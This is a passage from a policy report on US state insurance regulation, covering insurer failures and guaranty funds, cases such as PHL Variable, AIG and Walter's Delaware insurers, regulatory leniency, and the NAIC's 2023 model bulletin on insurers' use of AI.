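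The NAIC also wants the Federal Insurance Office abolished. Its *Eliminate the Federal Insurance Office* (2025) calls the office's role incompatible with state regulation and objects to powers such as issuing subpoenas. The NAIC welcomed a House bill from Representative Troy Downing in January 2026 that would replace the office with a Treasury representative with a narrower role. If Congress abolished the office, the states would no longer answer to the federal body that checked their reinsurance laws, but they would still have to keep those laws to remain accredited.

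## What happens when an insurer fails?

A failed insurer goes through receivership instead of bankruptcy, as NOLHGA's *Insolvent Insurance Companies* explains. The insurance commissioner of its home state begins the receivership by asking a state court for control of the company. The commissioner then tries to save the company or closes it. If it closes, guaranty funds in the policyholders' states pay their claims up to a limit.

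### Rehabilitation and liquidation

Suppose years of storm losses push Prairie Casualty's capital below the level at which Iowa's insurance commissioner must step in. The commissioner would ask an Iowa court for an order to rehabilitate or liquidate the company.

In rehabilitation, the commissioner runs Prairie in place of its managers, under the court's supervision, while looking for a way to save it, such as a sale to a stronger insurer. In liquidation, the court finds that Prairie is insolvent, and the commissioner sells its assets and divides the proceeds among the people it owes. Rehabilitation can quickly turn into liquidation. Kansas put Key Insurance into rehabilitation in March 2025 and obtained a liquidation order in April, according to S&P Global (2026).

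A judge can block a commissioner's moratorium on policy surrenders, as one recently did in South Carolina in the case of Atlantic Coast Life (Insurance Journal, *SC Judge Blocks Commissioner's Moratorium on Atlantic Coast Life Policy Surrenders*, 2026). A moratorium stops customers from cashing in their policies, including people who need their savings. Without one, though, the first customers to leave may get all their money and leave less for everyone else.

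State law also sets the order in which a failed insurer's debts are paid, usually starting with the costs of the receivership, then policyholders' claims, then other creditors' claims. In June 2013, for example, the estate of PHICO, a failed Pennsylvania insurer, had about $567 million, including $458 million it had already advanced to guaranty funds. Estimates in the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *PHICO Insurance Company* imply that, after unpaid administrative costs, this would cover roughly half of the $975 million in policy claims and leave nothing for another $42 million in lower-ranking claims.

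### What guaranty funds pay

Every state requires most licensed insurers to belong to a guaranty fund, with separate funds for life and health insurance and for property and casualty insurance. Most property and casualty funds collect money only after an insurer fails, by charging the remaining insurers, although GAO noted in 1987 that New York built a reserve in advance. In most states, insurers could recover these charges through higher prices or lower taxes, so policyholders and taxpayers paid much of the cost.

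A life and health fund generally starts paying once a court has found the insurer insolvent and ordered its liquidation. NOLHGA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that the fund in the state where the policyholder now lives normally pays, even if they bought the policy elsewhere. Most states base their laws on an NAIC model, but their limits differ.

Consider a life insurer in liquidation whose customer dies with $1 million of cover. The guaranty fund pays up to its limit, and the beneficiary can claim the rest from the failed company's estate. If the estate eventually pays 40 cents on the dollar, the result depends on where the customer lived:

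| | State with a $300,000 limit | State with a $500,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranty fund pays | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Estate pays 40% of the rest | $280,000 | $200,000 |
| Beneficiary receives | $580,000 | $700,000 |
| Beneficiary loses | $420,000 | $300,000 |

The estate's share may also take years to arrive.

Life insurance customers often need their cover to continue, because someone who has become ill since buying a policy may be unable to buy another. When a life or health insurer operating in several states gets into trouble, NOLHGA therefore forms a task force of officials from the affected states' funds to try to find a healthy insurer to take over the policies.

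### How often insurers fail

Property and casualty insolvencies rose from four in 1980 to 25 in 1985. The GAO's counts of later failures stop at 2000. For the period since then, the rating agency AM Best counted 433 "impaired" insurers in property and casualty (*Best's Special Report*, 2026) and 198 in life and health (a separate *Best's Special Report*).

| Period | What the source counted | Total | Average per year |
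|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1992 | Insurer failures (GAO) | 276 | 39 |
| 1993–2000 | Insurer failures (GAO) | 109 | 14 |
| 2000–2024 | Impaired property and casualty insurers (AM Best) | 433 | 17 |
| 2000–2024 | Impaired life and health insurers (AM Best) | 198 | 8 |

The GAO and AM Best figures are not directly comparable, because AM Best counts impaired insurers, which may recover. Of its 631 companies, 530 ended in insolvent liquidation, or about 21 a year. The United States had more than 4,100 active life and property/casualty insurers during the financial crisis, which suggests that roughly one in 200 fails each year.

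These counts are a poor measure of how much harm the failures did. S&P Global found that the ten insurers that entered receivership in 2025 had combined net assets of $275 million, compared with $5.6 billion for the five that did so in 2024. In early 1991, five large life insurers failed within months, affecting more than 1.3 million policyholders, according to the Society of Actuaries' *A 30-Year Retrospective of Risk-Based Capital*. By comparison, NOLHGA says that life and health guaranty funds have protected 3.2 million policyholders in all the multistate insolvencies since 1983.

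The life and health funds have provided over $30 billion in benefits in that time. Property and casualty funds had paid more than $35 billion on about 600 insolvencies over five decades, according to their national body, the NCIGF (2018). The annual cost varies widely. Insurance Journal reported that property and casualty insurers paid net charges of $903 million in 1987, $328 million in 2000 and $735 million in 2001. These are manageable sums for an industry that wrote more than $1 trillion in premiums in 2011.

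But individual failures are expensive for their size. *Property and Casualty Solvency Funds as a Tax and Social Insurance System* estimates that the net cost to guaranty funds averages about the same as the failed insurer's assets. This implies that a typical insurer owed about twice what it owned by the time it failed, so home states may be acting too late.

### The comparison with banks

In the 2009 NAIC article, Vaughan compared insurers' record with that of banks. About 150 banks had failed since January 2008. More than 500 banks and two life insurers had taken capital from the main federal rescue programme. Fewer than 1 per cent of life insurers and property and casualty insurers failed during the crisis, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *GAO: Financial Crisis Had Limited Effect On Policyholders*.

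The comparison has serious limits. A panic can destroy a bank much faster than a car insurer, because depositors can usually withdraw their money on demand, while a car insurance policy holds no savings to withdraw. Vaughan acknowledged that differences in business models and culture probably explained some of the gap. The failure totals also don't adjust for the size of the companies or the number in each industry.

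State regulators also eased some requirements during the crisis. GAO's *Insurance Markets* (2013) reports that the NAIC changed how it valued certain securities, which reduced the capital some insurers had to hold. The NAIC and some states also relaxed reporting rules for other assets. Rating agency officials told GAO that the reporting changes had little effect on insurers' actual financial condition. Insurers came through the crisis better than banks, but these figures can't show how much state regulation contributed.

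### PHL Variable

PHL Variable is a Connecticut life insurer with customers across the country. Nassau, the insurance arm of the private equity firm Golden Gate Capital, acquired PHL in 2016 by buying its parent company for $217 million. Connecticut placed PHL under formal supervision in March 2023, a state official said in InsuranceNewsNet's *Q and A*.

The commissioner petitioned to take over PHL on Friday, 17 May 2024, and the court granted the petition the following Monday with the company's consent, according to Locke Lord (2024). The order also covered two subsidiaries whose only business was reinsuring PHL's policies.

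The process since then has been slow. Regulators first estimated that the three companies had about $900 million less than they owed, AM Best's *Connecticut Commissioner Orders PHL Variable Insurance Into Rehabilitation* (2024) reported. Regulators expected the money to run out in 2030, with $1.46 billion in policyholder claims still unpaid. By the end of 2025 the shortfall was $2.3 billion, on liabilities of about $6 billion, according to Mealey's *PHL Audit Shows $6B In Liabilities, $2.3B Negative Surplus Amid Rehabilitation* (2026). Some of the increase may reflect better information rather than new losses, since Bloomberg Law's *Golden Gate Insurer PHL Veers to Liquidation as Rehab Hopes Fade* (2026) reported that regulators had found PHL in worse shape than they previously thought.

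The commissioner spent more than a year trying to sell the business. On 31 December 2025 he told the court that no available sale would give policyholders more than they would get from guaranty funds in a liquidation. At that point he expected a liquidation order in 2026, but Hilton (2026) reported in *PHL Variable liquidation pushed out to 2027, Connecticut regulators say* that it would not come until 2027 at the earliest. NOLHGA's *Company Insolvencies* anticipates liquidation before the end of 2027. The company could therefore spend three and a half years in receivership before most guaranty fund coverage begins.

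In the meantime, a court-ordered moratorium limits what PHL pays. People who already receive regular annuity payments still get them, and PHL pays up to $300,000 on each ordinary life insurance claim. In an example from the Connecticut Insurance Department's *PHL Receivership* (2025), the beneficiary of a $1 million policy has received $300,000 and must wait to learn how much of the other $700,000 will be paid. Most customers with ordinary life policies or annuities cannot cash them in or borrow against them, but they must keep paying any premiums due or risk losing their cover.

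PHL can make exceptions for hardship. By May 2026, it had approved 378 of about 574 applications and paid out $10.8 million (Hilton 2026, *Rehabilitator*). Its cash and short-term investments had grown from $170 million to $594 million in 15 months, partly because the moratorium held back claims. The moratorium protects the money available to policyholders as a group but disadvantages those whose claims fall due first.

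Connecticut estimates that guaranty funds will fully cover about 70 per cent of policyholders, but the rest could lose a great deal. About 3,200 of PHL's 8,000 active universal life policies (a flexible form of permanent life insurance) exceed the relevant state's guaranty limit. Hilton (2026), in *CT commissioner*, reports that institutional investors appear to own only 343 of those, although their policies are unusually large. The court has let some customers choose modified policies, which could reduce the death benefits PHL owes by up to $4.1 billion. A buyer may still offer benefits above the guaranty limits, but nobody yet knows how much.

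Policyholders are also trying to recover money from PHL's former owners. Law360's *Policyholders Say RICO Plot 'Pillaged' Insurer's Assets* describes a racketeering suit by people who hold $5 million in policies but face a $300,000 cap on benefits. Claims Journal's *Golden Gate Sued Over Insurer's $2.2 Billion Capital Shortfall* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse Golden Gate of self-dealing and mismanagement. The commissioner is investigating possible claims too. Nassau and Golden Gate dispute the claims.

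### AIG in 2008

American International Group (AIG), a financial conglomerate that owned many insurers, nearly collapsed in September 2008. *Federal and state regulators grapple over insurance supervision* puts the cost of the federal rescue at $182 billion. State insurance regulators supervised only one of the two parts of the group that caused the near-collapse.

Much of the loss came from AIG Financial Products, a derivatives unit based in London. It had sold American and European banks credit default swaps, which are contracts that protect the buyer against losses on debt. As asset prices fell, the banks demanded collateral that AIG could not provide. The unit was not an insurer, so state insurance regulators did not supervise it. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw the parent company because AIG owned a savings bank.

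AIG's state-regulated life insurers also lost money by lending out securities. An insurer lends a bond to another firm, takes cash as collateral and invests the cash. When the borrower returns the bond, the insurer must return the cash. AIG's problems led borrowers to ask for their cash back all at once, and the insurers could not easily sell their investments without taking losses.

Vaughan, writing in a personal capacity while running the NAIC, saw the episode mainly as a failure of federal supervision. Vaughan argued that it was no accident that AIG kept the swaps outside its insurers, which would have had to meet capital and reserve requirements for them. State regulators had noticed the securities lending and were working with AIG to reduce it, but the run started before they finished. New York's insurance department testified that the lending losses would not have made the insurers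 insolvent.

Critics focused on the powers the states lacked. In 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of federal regulators, considered the risks posed by another large insurer, MetLife. It argued that state regulators could not order an insurer's parent or sister companies to act to protect the insurer or the wider financial system. It added that the states had never tested their powers on a distressed insurer as large and complex as MetLife, according to an extract in *The Role of Federal Government in Insurance Regulation*.

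Vaughan was right that state examiners did not cause the losses on derivatives. But the defence is weaker on securities lending, because the states supervised the companies that did the lending and had not brought the risk under control in time. The derivatives unit's troubles also set off a run on the insurers, even though they were legally separate. New York's claim about solvency is hard to test because federal money arrived before anyone could see how the insurers would manage without it.

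The NAIC later required more detailed reports on securities lending and revised its model law to give regulators a better view of whole insurance groups. Most states had not yet adopted the revisions when the GAO reported in 2013. The federal council has since removed all insurers from its list of systemically important companies, but the states have never had to resolve a failure as large as AIG's without federal help.

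### What the failure system assumes

Receivership works best when a company's debts come due slowly. Much of what PHL owes is death benefits and annuity payments due years from now, so Connecticut can keep paying smaller claims while it looks for a buyer. A moratorium can delay payments to customers who want their money sooner. AIG's securities borrowers wanted their cash back immediately, which left no time for a process like PHL's.

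Guaranty funds also depend on money being an adequate remedy and on enough healthy insurers remaining to provide it. Those are usually reasonable assumptions in insurance, where the failed insurer had promised to pay money. They would be much less reasonable if a frontier AI developer's model had helped someone carry out a deadly attack. People could die long before a court appointed a receiver, and a charge on the surviving developers could compensate the victims' families but not undo the deaths.

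## Do home states go easy on their own insurers?

Home states sometimes go easy on insurers. States have openly competed to host lightly regulated reinsurers, and commissioners are much slower to take over failing insurers before elections. It is less clear whether home states knowingly let their own companies take risks at the expense of policyholders elsewhere. A federal investigation into two Delaware life insurers revived that question in 2026.

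### Why a home state might be lenient

Prairie Casualty's head office brings Iowa jobs and tax revenue. Suppose only 3 per cent of its policyholders live there. If Prairie fails, guaranty funds in the policyholders' own states pay most of the claims, so nearly all of that cost falls outside Iowa. A strict Iowa regulator would mainly protect Texans and Floridians, and might lose local jobs by doing so. Prairie could also threaten to move to Nebraska. If many states took such threats seriously, each might relax its supervision to keep its insurers or attract new ones.

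Critics of the state system worry that insurers will pick the most accommodating state and that officials will bend rules to win their business, according to Claims Journal's *Warren Presses Insurance Watchdogs for Answers Amid Walter Probe* (2026). A state doesn't need to host an insurer's headquarters to become its main regulator. Brighthouse Financial is based in Charlotte, North Carolina, but the application to take over its life insurance company went to Delaware.

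Defenders of the system reply that other states can examine Prairie themselves or suspend its certificate of authority, and that accreditation sets a minimum standard for Iowa's work. These checks probably prevent extreme leniency. But suspending a certificate stops new sales without helping the Texans who already own policies, and the lost business could push a weak company closer to failure. Before it can act, Texas also has to find out that something is wrong, and it relies mainly on what Prairie reports and Iowa verifies.

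Insurers may also have good reasons to gather in one state, so a large number of them there doesn't prove that the state's regulator is weak. Iowa coordinates the supervision of several large life insurance groups, including Transamerica and Principal, so its staff have experience that a smaller department would lack. Its commissioner, Doug Ommen, argued in National Mortgage News' *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?* that state regulators are responding to changes in the industry with "guardrails and guidelines".

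### Captive reinsurers

The clearest example of states competing for insurance business involves captives, reinsurers that belong to the same group as the insurers they cover. The NAIC introduced rules in 2000 and 2003 that made life insurers hold much larger reserves against some policies. In 2002 South Carolina began to let life insurers set up captives that reduced those reserves, and 26 states eventually passed some version of its law. *Shadow Insurance* (Koijen and Yogo, 2013) explains that states wanted the jobs and tax revenue.

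Suppose the NAIC's rules require an insurer to hold $100 million against a set of policies, but ordinary American accounting would require only $60 million. The insurer transfers the policies to its own captive. The captive holds $60 million in investments and a $40 million letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay if needed. The group now has $40 million to use elsewhere but still owes its policyholders as much as before. With ordinary reinsurance, an unrelated company would have taken on some of the risk.

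Vermont required captives to have only $250,000 in equity and let them count letters of credit as assets. Their accounts were confidential even from regulators in other states, who could therefore hardly provide the scrutiny that is supposed to restrain a lenient home state. Vermont also carried none of the risk directly. If a captive failed, its debts would return to the original insurer and, if that insurer failed too, to guaranty funds in the states where the policies had been sold.

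Koijen and Yogo studied the reinsurance agreements that American life insurers reported from 2002 to 2012. They counted a reinsurer as "shadow" if it belonged to the insurer's own group, had no AM Best rating, and was exempt from the reporting and capital rules in the insurer's home state. The liabilities insurers moved to these companies grew from $11 billion to $364 billion. In 2012 only 78 of the 521 insurers used them, but those 78 had about half the market. They transferred 25 cents of every dollar they insured, up from 2 cents a decade earlier. New York's Metropolitan Life had a net $39.1 billion with reinsurers, nearly three times its own capital, and most of the MetLife group's reinsurance stayed within the group.

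The business moved to places with lighter capital rules or lower taxes:

| Destination of reinsurance within insurance groups | Share in 2002 | Share in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina and Vermont | Almost none | 19% |
| Bermuda, Barbados and the Cayman Islands | 9% | 46% |

Reinsurance between unrelated companies did not shift this way, which suggests that insurers put their captives in these places because of the rules there. But more of the business went offshore than to South Carolina and Vermont. A state that refused to host captives might have lost them to Bermuda, so an agreement among the states would not have ended the competition.

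The effect on policyholders is harder to measure. Koijen and Yogo estimated that shadow insurance cut the average company's life insurance prices by 10 per cent and raised annual sales by $6.8 billion. They also estimated that, after adjusting for the hidden risk, the average company using it had a risk-based capital ratio 53 percentage points lower and was 3.5 times as likely to default within ten years. These estimates depend on assumptions about captives' finances, because almost no state published their accounts. Iowa did, and those accounts, along with a 2013 investigation by New York's regulator, suggested that captives had much less equity than ordinary insurers.

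Some of this may have corrected reserve rules that were too strict, in which case customers gained from the lower prices. But if states thought the reserves were excessive, they could have changed the rules openly. Instead, they let insurers move the policies to companies that other regulators could not inspect.

The NAIC tightened its rules starting in 2015. Under its Actuarial Guideline 48, an insurer that moves these policies to a captive must back a core part of the reserve with cash and high-quality securities, and can use weaker assets, such as letters of credit, only for the rest. The NAIC put similar requirements into a model regulation in 2016 and later made that model an accreditation standard. In 2017 it also began replacing the fixed reserve formulas with calculations that reflect each insurer's own experience, which gave companies less reason to use captives. The reforms were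 substantial, but they exempted most existing arrangements and came more than a decade after South Carolina's law.

### Elections and career incentives

Commissioners also have personal reasons to put off unpopular decisions. *Do elections delay regulatory action?* (Leverty and Grace, 2018) examined about 3,200 property and casualty insurers from 1989 to 2011, a period with 300 relevant elections. States elect their commissioners, or the governors who appoint them, in different years. The study could therefore compare insurers in states with an approaching election to insurers elsewhere, and each state's insurers to themselves in other years.

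They found that regulators were 78 per cent less likely to intervene in an insurer in the year before an election. If regulators would normally have stepped in at 50 companies, they would have done so at only 11. The delay was more than twice as large as the one other researchers had found for American banks.

Fierce Healthcare's *States less likely to take action against failing insurers during election years* reported that commissioners ordered about 44 per cent fewer discretionary examinations in the year before an election than in the year after. The number of insurers that met the conditions for such an examination showed no similar pattern. Workload alone apparently does not explain the difference, since the number of staff who monitored solvency and the number of routine financial examinations did not change with the electoral cycle.

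Elected commissioners delayed before every election, close or not, while appointed commissioners delayed only when the governor who had appointed them faced a close race. Leverty and Grace found no difference between the two groups in years without an election, so elected commissioners do not seem to be more lenient in general.

The delays shortened after 1994, when the NAIC's model law on risk-based capital took effect. The law had more effect on appointed commissioners than on elected ones. The shorter delays are some of the best evidence that a common rule can limit a home state's discretion.

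Leverty and Grace's design makes it hard to attribute the delays to anything except elections. But commissioners may have delayed because they feared the headlines that follow a failure, not because they wanted to help local companies at other states' expense. The study also compares election years with other years, so it can't detect leniency that is the same every year.

Delay probably makes failures more expensive, but the evidence for this is weaker. Leverty and Grace call their results on cost suggestive. *Insurance Company Failures* (Grace, Klein and Phillips, 2003) found that insurer insolvencies cost three to five times as much as those of other financial institutions, and concluded that regulators' self-interested behaviour before and after the failure added significantly to the cost.

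Elections can also make regulators tougher on insurers. *How the Unorganized Mass Public (Sometimes) Gets Represented in Regulatory Politics* examines what state regulators did after storms and other natural disasters. Elected regulators were more likely to side with consumers when an election was near, even if this imposed costs on the industry.

The two results are compatible. Homeowners whose insurer refuses their claims after a hurricane live in the commissioner's state, know they have a problem, and can vote. An insolvent insurer's policyholders mostly live elsewhere, and few of them know anything is wrong until the regulator acts. Elections therefore encourage commissioners to handle local complaints well, but do much less to encourage good solvency supervision, the part of the job that other states rely on.

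Commissioners' career plans may also affect how strictly they regulate. Tenekedjieva's *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (2022) points out that commissioners have a lot of personal discretion and that some leave office to work for the industry. Those who hope to do so have a reason not to antagonise potential employers. Unlike the desire to protect local jobs, this could make them lenient towards insurers from any state.

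### The Delaware Life and Clear Spring case

Mark Walter, the chief executive of the investment firm Guggenheim Partners and an owner of the Los Angeles Dodgers, owns two Delaware insurers, Delaware Life and Clear Spring Life and Annuity. An insurer may lend money to its owner's other businesses, but it must report the loans as affiliated. Regulators need to know about these loans because an owner might borrow policyholders' money on terms that no outside lender would accept. If the owner's businesses failed, the insurer could lose the money it lent and its owner's financial support at the same time.

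In filings on 26 June 2026, the two insurers revealed that federal prosecutors had asked why they had not disclosed billions of dollars of such loans. Delaware Life had told regulators that about $1.4 billion, or 3 per cent of its invested assets, involved parties related to Walter's other businesses. The corrected figure was more than $17 billion, or at least 39 per cent, according to *Walter fallout tests state annuity regulators* (Cohen, 2026). For American life insurers as a whole, affiliated investments were about 5 per cent of cash and invested assets. Together, Delaware Life and Clear Spring had failed to label more than $20 billion of loans correctly.

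The insurers' own filings show that the original labels were wrong. The insurers corrected the labels only after the US Department of Justice sent subpoenas, according to Claims Journal's *Probe of Mark Walter's Insurers Spotlights Gaps in Regulatory Patchwork* (2026).

No one has established that the loans were hidden deliberately. The FBI, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the US attorney's office in Manhattan are investigating, but as of mid-November they had not accused Walter or his companies of wrongdoing. Walter and the companies deny any fraud, and his holding company says nobody has been harmed. Dan Towriss, who runs both insurers, reportedly told prosecutors that he had not known about the loans to Walter's other businesses.

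#### The short-term loans

The insurers also seem to have reduced the capital they had to hold by making long-term loans look short-term. In December 2018, for example, Delaware Life lent $40 million for six months. When the loan came due, the company replaced it with another six-month loan, and kept doing so for years. It had still not collected the money in December 2025.

This matters because the capital formula treats some short-term investments as very safe, whoever the borrower is. An insurer might need $30 million in capital against a risky $100 million long-term loan, but only $390,000 if it could report the same loan as a qualifying short-term investment.

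*Walter's Insurers Skirted Capital Rules With 'Rolling' Loophole* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Bloomberg analysis, found that the two insurers held about $5 billion in short-term investments in 2025. This was about 9 per cent of their invested assets, compared with an industry average of less than 1 per cent. Nearly all of the $5 billion was loans to companies that Walter controlled. The claim that this was a strategy to save capital relies partly on an anonymous source, but the holdings are hard to explain otherwise.

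The NAIC's staff had warned about such rollovers in 2019. They drafted a rule to raise capital charges on short-term debts that insurers repeatedly renewed, but it did not cover the type of transaction that Walter's companies used most. After insurers objected, a working group adopted an even narrower version. Delaware is not solely to blame for that decision, since the weakness was in a formula that every state used.

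#### What has happened since

The insurers have not failed. S&P Global Ratings kept Delaware Life's rating at A− but changed its outlook to negative. Two banks, Truist and Fifth Third, stopped selling the company's products in late August. Walter's insurance group has said its capital is strong and that it will sharply reduce its affiliated investments by the end of 2026. In September, *Cadillac F1 owners face insurance-linked class action* (Insurance Business, 2026) reported a lawsuit against Walter. According to a one-line November report by Eastmoney, a Chinese financial news site, he has explored selling Delaware Life.

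The investigation may also involve more insurers. Bloomberg reported in November that companies run by Walter's longtime associates had lent about $21 billion to firms that appear to channel money to him. Those loans may be legal, and Walter's businesses may not have received all of the money.

### How much of the blame belongs to Delaware?

Marc Rowan, the chief executive of the investment firm Apollo, criticised Delaware's regulators at a conference in September. Walter had owned stakes in three famous sports teams, and Rowan asked how a regulator could have missed the related loans. "What are you doing as a regulator?" he said. He also accused a few states of creating "onshore Caymans", meaning rules for reinsurers as loose as those in the Cayman Islands, to make local companies more competitive. National Mortgage News reports that some states may require as little as $2 million to $50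 million from a reinsurer, while the 2017 agreement with the European Union set a minimum of $250 million.

Rowan has a commercial interest in this argument. Apollo owns Athene, a large annuity seller that competes with Delaware Life, and stricter rules for reinsurers elsewhere could hurt other rivals. Claims Journal's *Apollo's Rowan Blasts Regulators for Handling of Walter Insurers* (2026) notes that Athene has become a model for investment firms that want to use insurers' money, an approach that can itself create conflicts of interest. His criticism of Delaware is still reasonable, and Schwarcz, who has no such stake, also said the loans "should have been on their radar for a long time".

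Delaware's problem may have been a shortage of staff more than an unwillingness to act. Its insurance department is responsible for about $1.2 billion in life insurance premiums per employee, more than any other state regulator. The department had a budget of $32 million in the 2025 financial year and oversaw about 150 Delaware insurers and 1,500 from elsewhere, according to Insurance Business' *Delaware Insurance Department*. But a state is also being lenient if it welcomes large insurers without hiring enough people to supervise them, even if no official decides to ignore a problem.

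Political pressure is possible too. Trinidad Navarro of Delaware is one of 11 elected commissioners, and insurers can spend money on their elections. There is no public evidence that such pressure affected his department's handling of Walter's companies, and the department declined to comment to Bloomberg.

The other states did not catch the problem either, as far as the public record shows. They could read the same annual statements, and Delaware Life was almost certainly large enough for the NAIC's analysts to monitor. Pete Dziedzic, who runs an insurance consulting firm, told Cohen that "no regulator looked into" the difference between the reported 3 per cent and the true figure. He thinks regulators did their jobs but lacked the right tools. Better tools would help, but his explanation seems too generous to Delaware, which had the power to examine the insurers' loans and ask who the borrowers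 were.

Home states do not always protect their insurers. South Carolina, which began the competition for captives, ordered two insurers owned by Advantage Capital Holdings to stop writing new business. After a judge overturned that order, the state's regulator recently tried to take control of both insurers, based on new information.

Delaware also took a long time to review the investment firm Aquarian's proposed $4.1 billion purchase of Brighthouse. In August the Delaware Department of Insurance (2026) said it was using outside experts to assess the application. The sale missed its original deadline while the regulator investigated where Aquarian's money came from. Brighthouse ended the talks in December (Nair 2026, *Brighthouse Ends Talks on $4.1 Billion Sale to Aquarian*). Much of this review took place after the news about Walter's insurers, so it is weak evidence of how careful Delaware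 was before then.

### The NAIC's reply to Senator Warren

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the NAIC on 10 September. She asked whether it was checking other insurers for similar conduct and whether the country needed stronger federal or state rules. She pointed out that life insurers' holdings of private credit (lending outside banks and public bond markets) had grown from $386 billion in 2014 to $849 billion in 2024.

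The NAIC replied in a letter on 24 September that its reforms did not reflect a "regulatory vacuum requiring enhanced federal guardrails". It said that insurers have had to report an investment as affiliated since 2023 if it contains an affiliate's debt, however they structure the deal, and have had to classify bonds by their economic substance since January 2025. It also said that it can now challenge credit ratings that insurers obtain privately, and that insurers must give more detail about private investments starting with their year-end 2026 filings.

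These are useful changes, but the letter's account of the industry is hard to accept. According to Cohen, the NAIC wrote that it knew of no "material instance" in which a private firm had mislabelled risky investments bought with policyholders' money or left them out of its reports. Delaware Life and Clear Spring had corrected their figures three months earlier. The NAIC may have meant something narrower, but Claims Journal reported that it declined to discuss individual companies and referred questions about these two to Delaware.

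Warren is unlikely to get a federal regulator soon. In May, before the insurers' disclosures, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the administration "a strong supporter" of state regulation, in remarks the NAIC published.

The 2023 reporting rule was already in force when Delaware Life gave regulators the wrong figure for 2025. More detailed forms will therefore help only if examiners check insurers' answers, for example by tracing a sample of loans to the people who control the borrowers. States that rely on a frontier developer's own account of its safety tests would need similar checks.

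## What does the 2023 AI bulletin ask of insurers?

The NAIC's main text on insurers' use of AI is a model bulletin that its members adopted on 4 December 2023. It is a template for a letter from a commissioner to every insurer licensed in the state. In it, the commissioner reminds insurers that existing insurance law applies to decisions they make with AI, describes how they should manage the technology, and lists the documents that examiners may ask to see.

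Suppose Prairie Casualty, the hypothetical Iowa insurer, buys a model that scores home-insurance claims for fraud from 0 to 100. Prairie pays low-scoring claims quickly and sends any claim above 80 to its investigators, who may take weeks. In one year the model flags 500 of 10,000 claims, and the investigators find fraud in 150 of them. The customers who filed the other 350 are honest and wait longer for their money.

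### The laws behind the bulletin

The bulletin creates no new legal duties. The NAIC (2023) based it on five of its older model laws and left blanks where each state cites its own version:

| NAIC model law | What it covers | What it means for the fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Trade Practices Act | Unfair or deceptive conduct | Prairie may not discriminate unfairly between customers, even if software made the choice |
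| Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act | How insurers investigate and settle claims | Flagged claims must get the same lawful treatment as any others |
| Corporate Governance Annual Disclosure Act | Yearly reports on how an insurer is run | Prairie's report must cover how it governs AI that affects consumers |
| Property and Casualty Model Rating Law | Prices that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory | Applies if Prairie also uses the scores to set premiums |
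| Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law | How regulators investigate insurers' treatment of customers | Any state where Prairie does business can investigate how it uses the model there |

These laws require, at a minimum, that an insurer's decisions not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory", whatever tools it used to make them. This requirement binds Prairie, but most of the rest of the bulletin describes what a department expects, usually with the word "should". The closing paragraphs allow insurers to show in other ways that they obey the law.

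Prairie would break the law if it refused valid claims because of an arbitrary score, even if it had excellent written policies on AI. Never having written down how it manages AI would probably not break the law by itself, as long as Prairie settled every claim lawfully.

### What counts as AI, and as harm

The bulletin defines "AI system" broadly, as any machine-based system whose predictions, recommendations or other outputs influence decisions, so the fraud model qualifies even though a human investigator has the final say. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) asked the NAIC to exclude traditional actuarial models and software that only follows fixed rules, in a letter included in *Second Draft Comments* (2023). The NAIC did not add the exclusion.

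The definition of harm is much narrower. An "adverse consumer outcome" is a decision that hurts a consumer in a way that violates insurance standards, so it is already illegal. The delays to Prairie's 350 honest customers would count if, for example, the score had so little connection to fraud that the investigations were arbitrary, but not if Prairie had good reasons to investigate and did so properly. This limits what the bulletin can achieve, because its main aim is to reduce the risk of adverse consumer outcomes.

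### The written programme

The NAIC expects every insurer to have a written programme for AI systems that make or support regulated decisions. Senior managers should run it and answer to the board or one of its committees. It should cover each system from design to retirement, in every part of the business from product development to claims. An insurer can build the programme into its existing risk management or borrow from an outside framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

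How strict the controls are depends on the insurer's own assessment of the risk. Prairie should consider what kind of decision the model affects, how badly a mistake could hurt a customer, how much humans are involved, whether Prairie can explain the result, and how far it relies on outside suppliers. A tool that drafts marketing emails might need only light checks. The fraud model needs stricter ones, because a wrong flag could leave a family waiting for money to repair their roof. But if Prairie underestimates the risk, its controls will probably be weak.

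For the fraud model, Prairie would record who approved the purchase, what the model is for, what data it uses and how staff should detect and correct errors. The programme should also include a way to tell customers that AI is in use and to give them an appropriate amount of information about it.

### Testing and purchased models

The NAIC "expects" insurers to have a programme but only "encourages" them to test for errors, bias and unfair discrimination. The programme should address validation and retesting "as necessary". Prairie might compare the model's results on data held back during development with its results on real claims, or have experienced investigators check a sample of scores. Prairie should also watch for model drift, which is a decline in performance as conditions change. A model trained on data from calm years might flag a sudden wave of honest hail claims as suspicious.

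The bulletin does not require a particular method, pass mark or schedule for these tests. Prairie could find that only 30 per cent of the claims it flags are fraudulent and still not know whether its regulator considers that acceptable.

Prairie must still comply with the law when it buys the model from a vendor. It should investigate the vendor and its data before relying on them. "Where appropriate and available", its contract should let Prairie audit the vendor or see independent audits, and should require the vendor to cooperate with regulators.

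That qualification matters for companies with little bargaining power. At a meeting of the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2023), a trade body for life insurers warned that smaller companies may be less able to negotiate with vendors. If Prairie's vendor refuses to explain how it calculates the scores, the bulletin does not forbid the purchase, but Prairie would still have to defend decisions based on a model it could not fully inspect.

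### What a regulator may ask to see

If Pennsylvania homeowners complained that Prairie was holding up their claims, the state's insurance department could ask for the written programme, evidence that Prairie follows it, and an inventory of the models it uses. The department could then ask where the fraud model's data came from, why Prairie chose 80 as the threshold, how it tested the model, and whether it checked for drift. It could also request the vendor contract, any audits, and the research Prairie did before buying the model.

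Prairie should expect these questions even if it has no AI programme, so the list has more practical force than its status as guidance suggests. Prairie may not be legally required to keep an inventory of its models, but examiners already have the power to ask which ones it uses, and it will look bad if it doesn't know.

### From the 2020 principles to the dispute over "bias"

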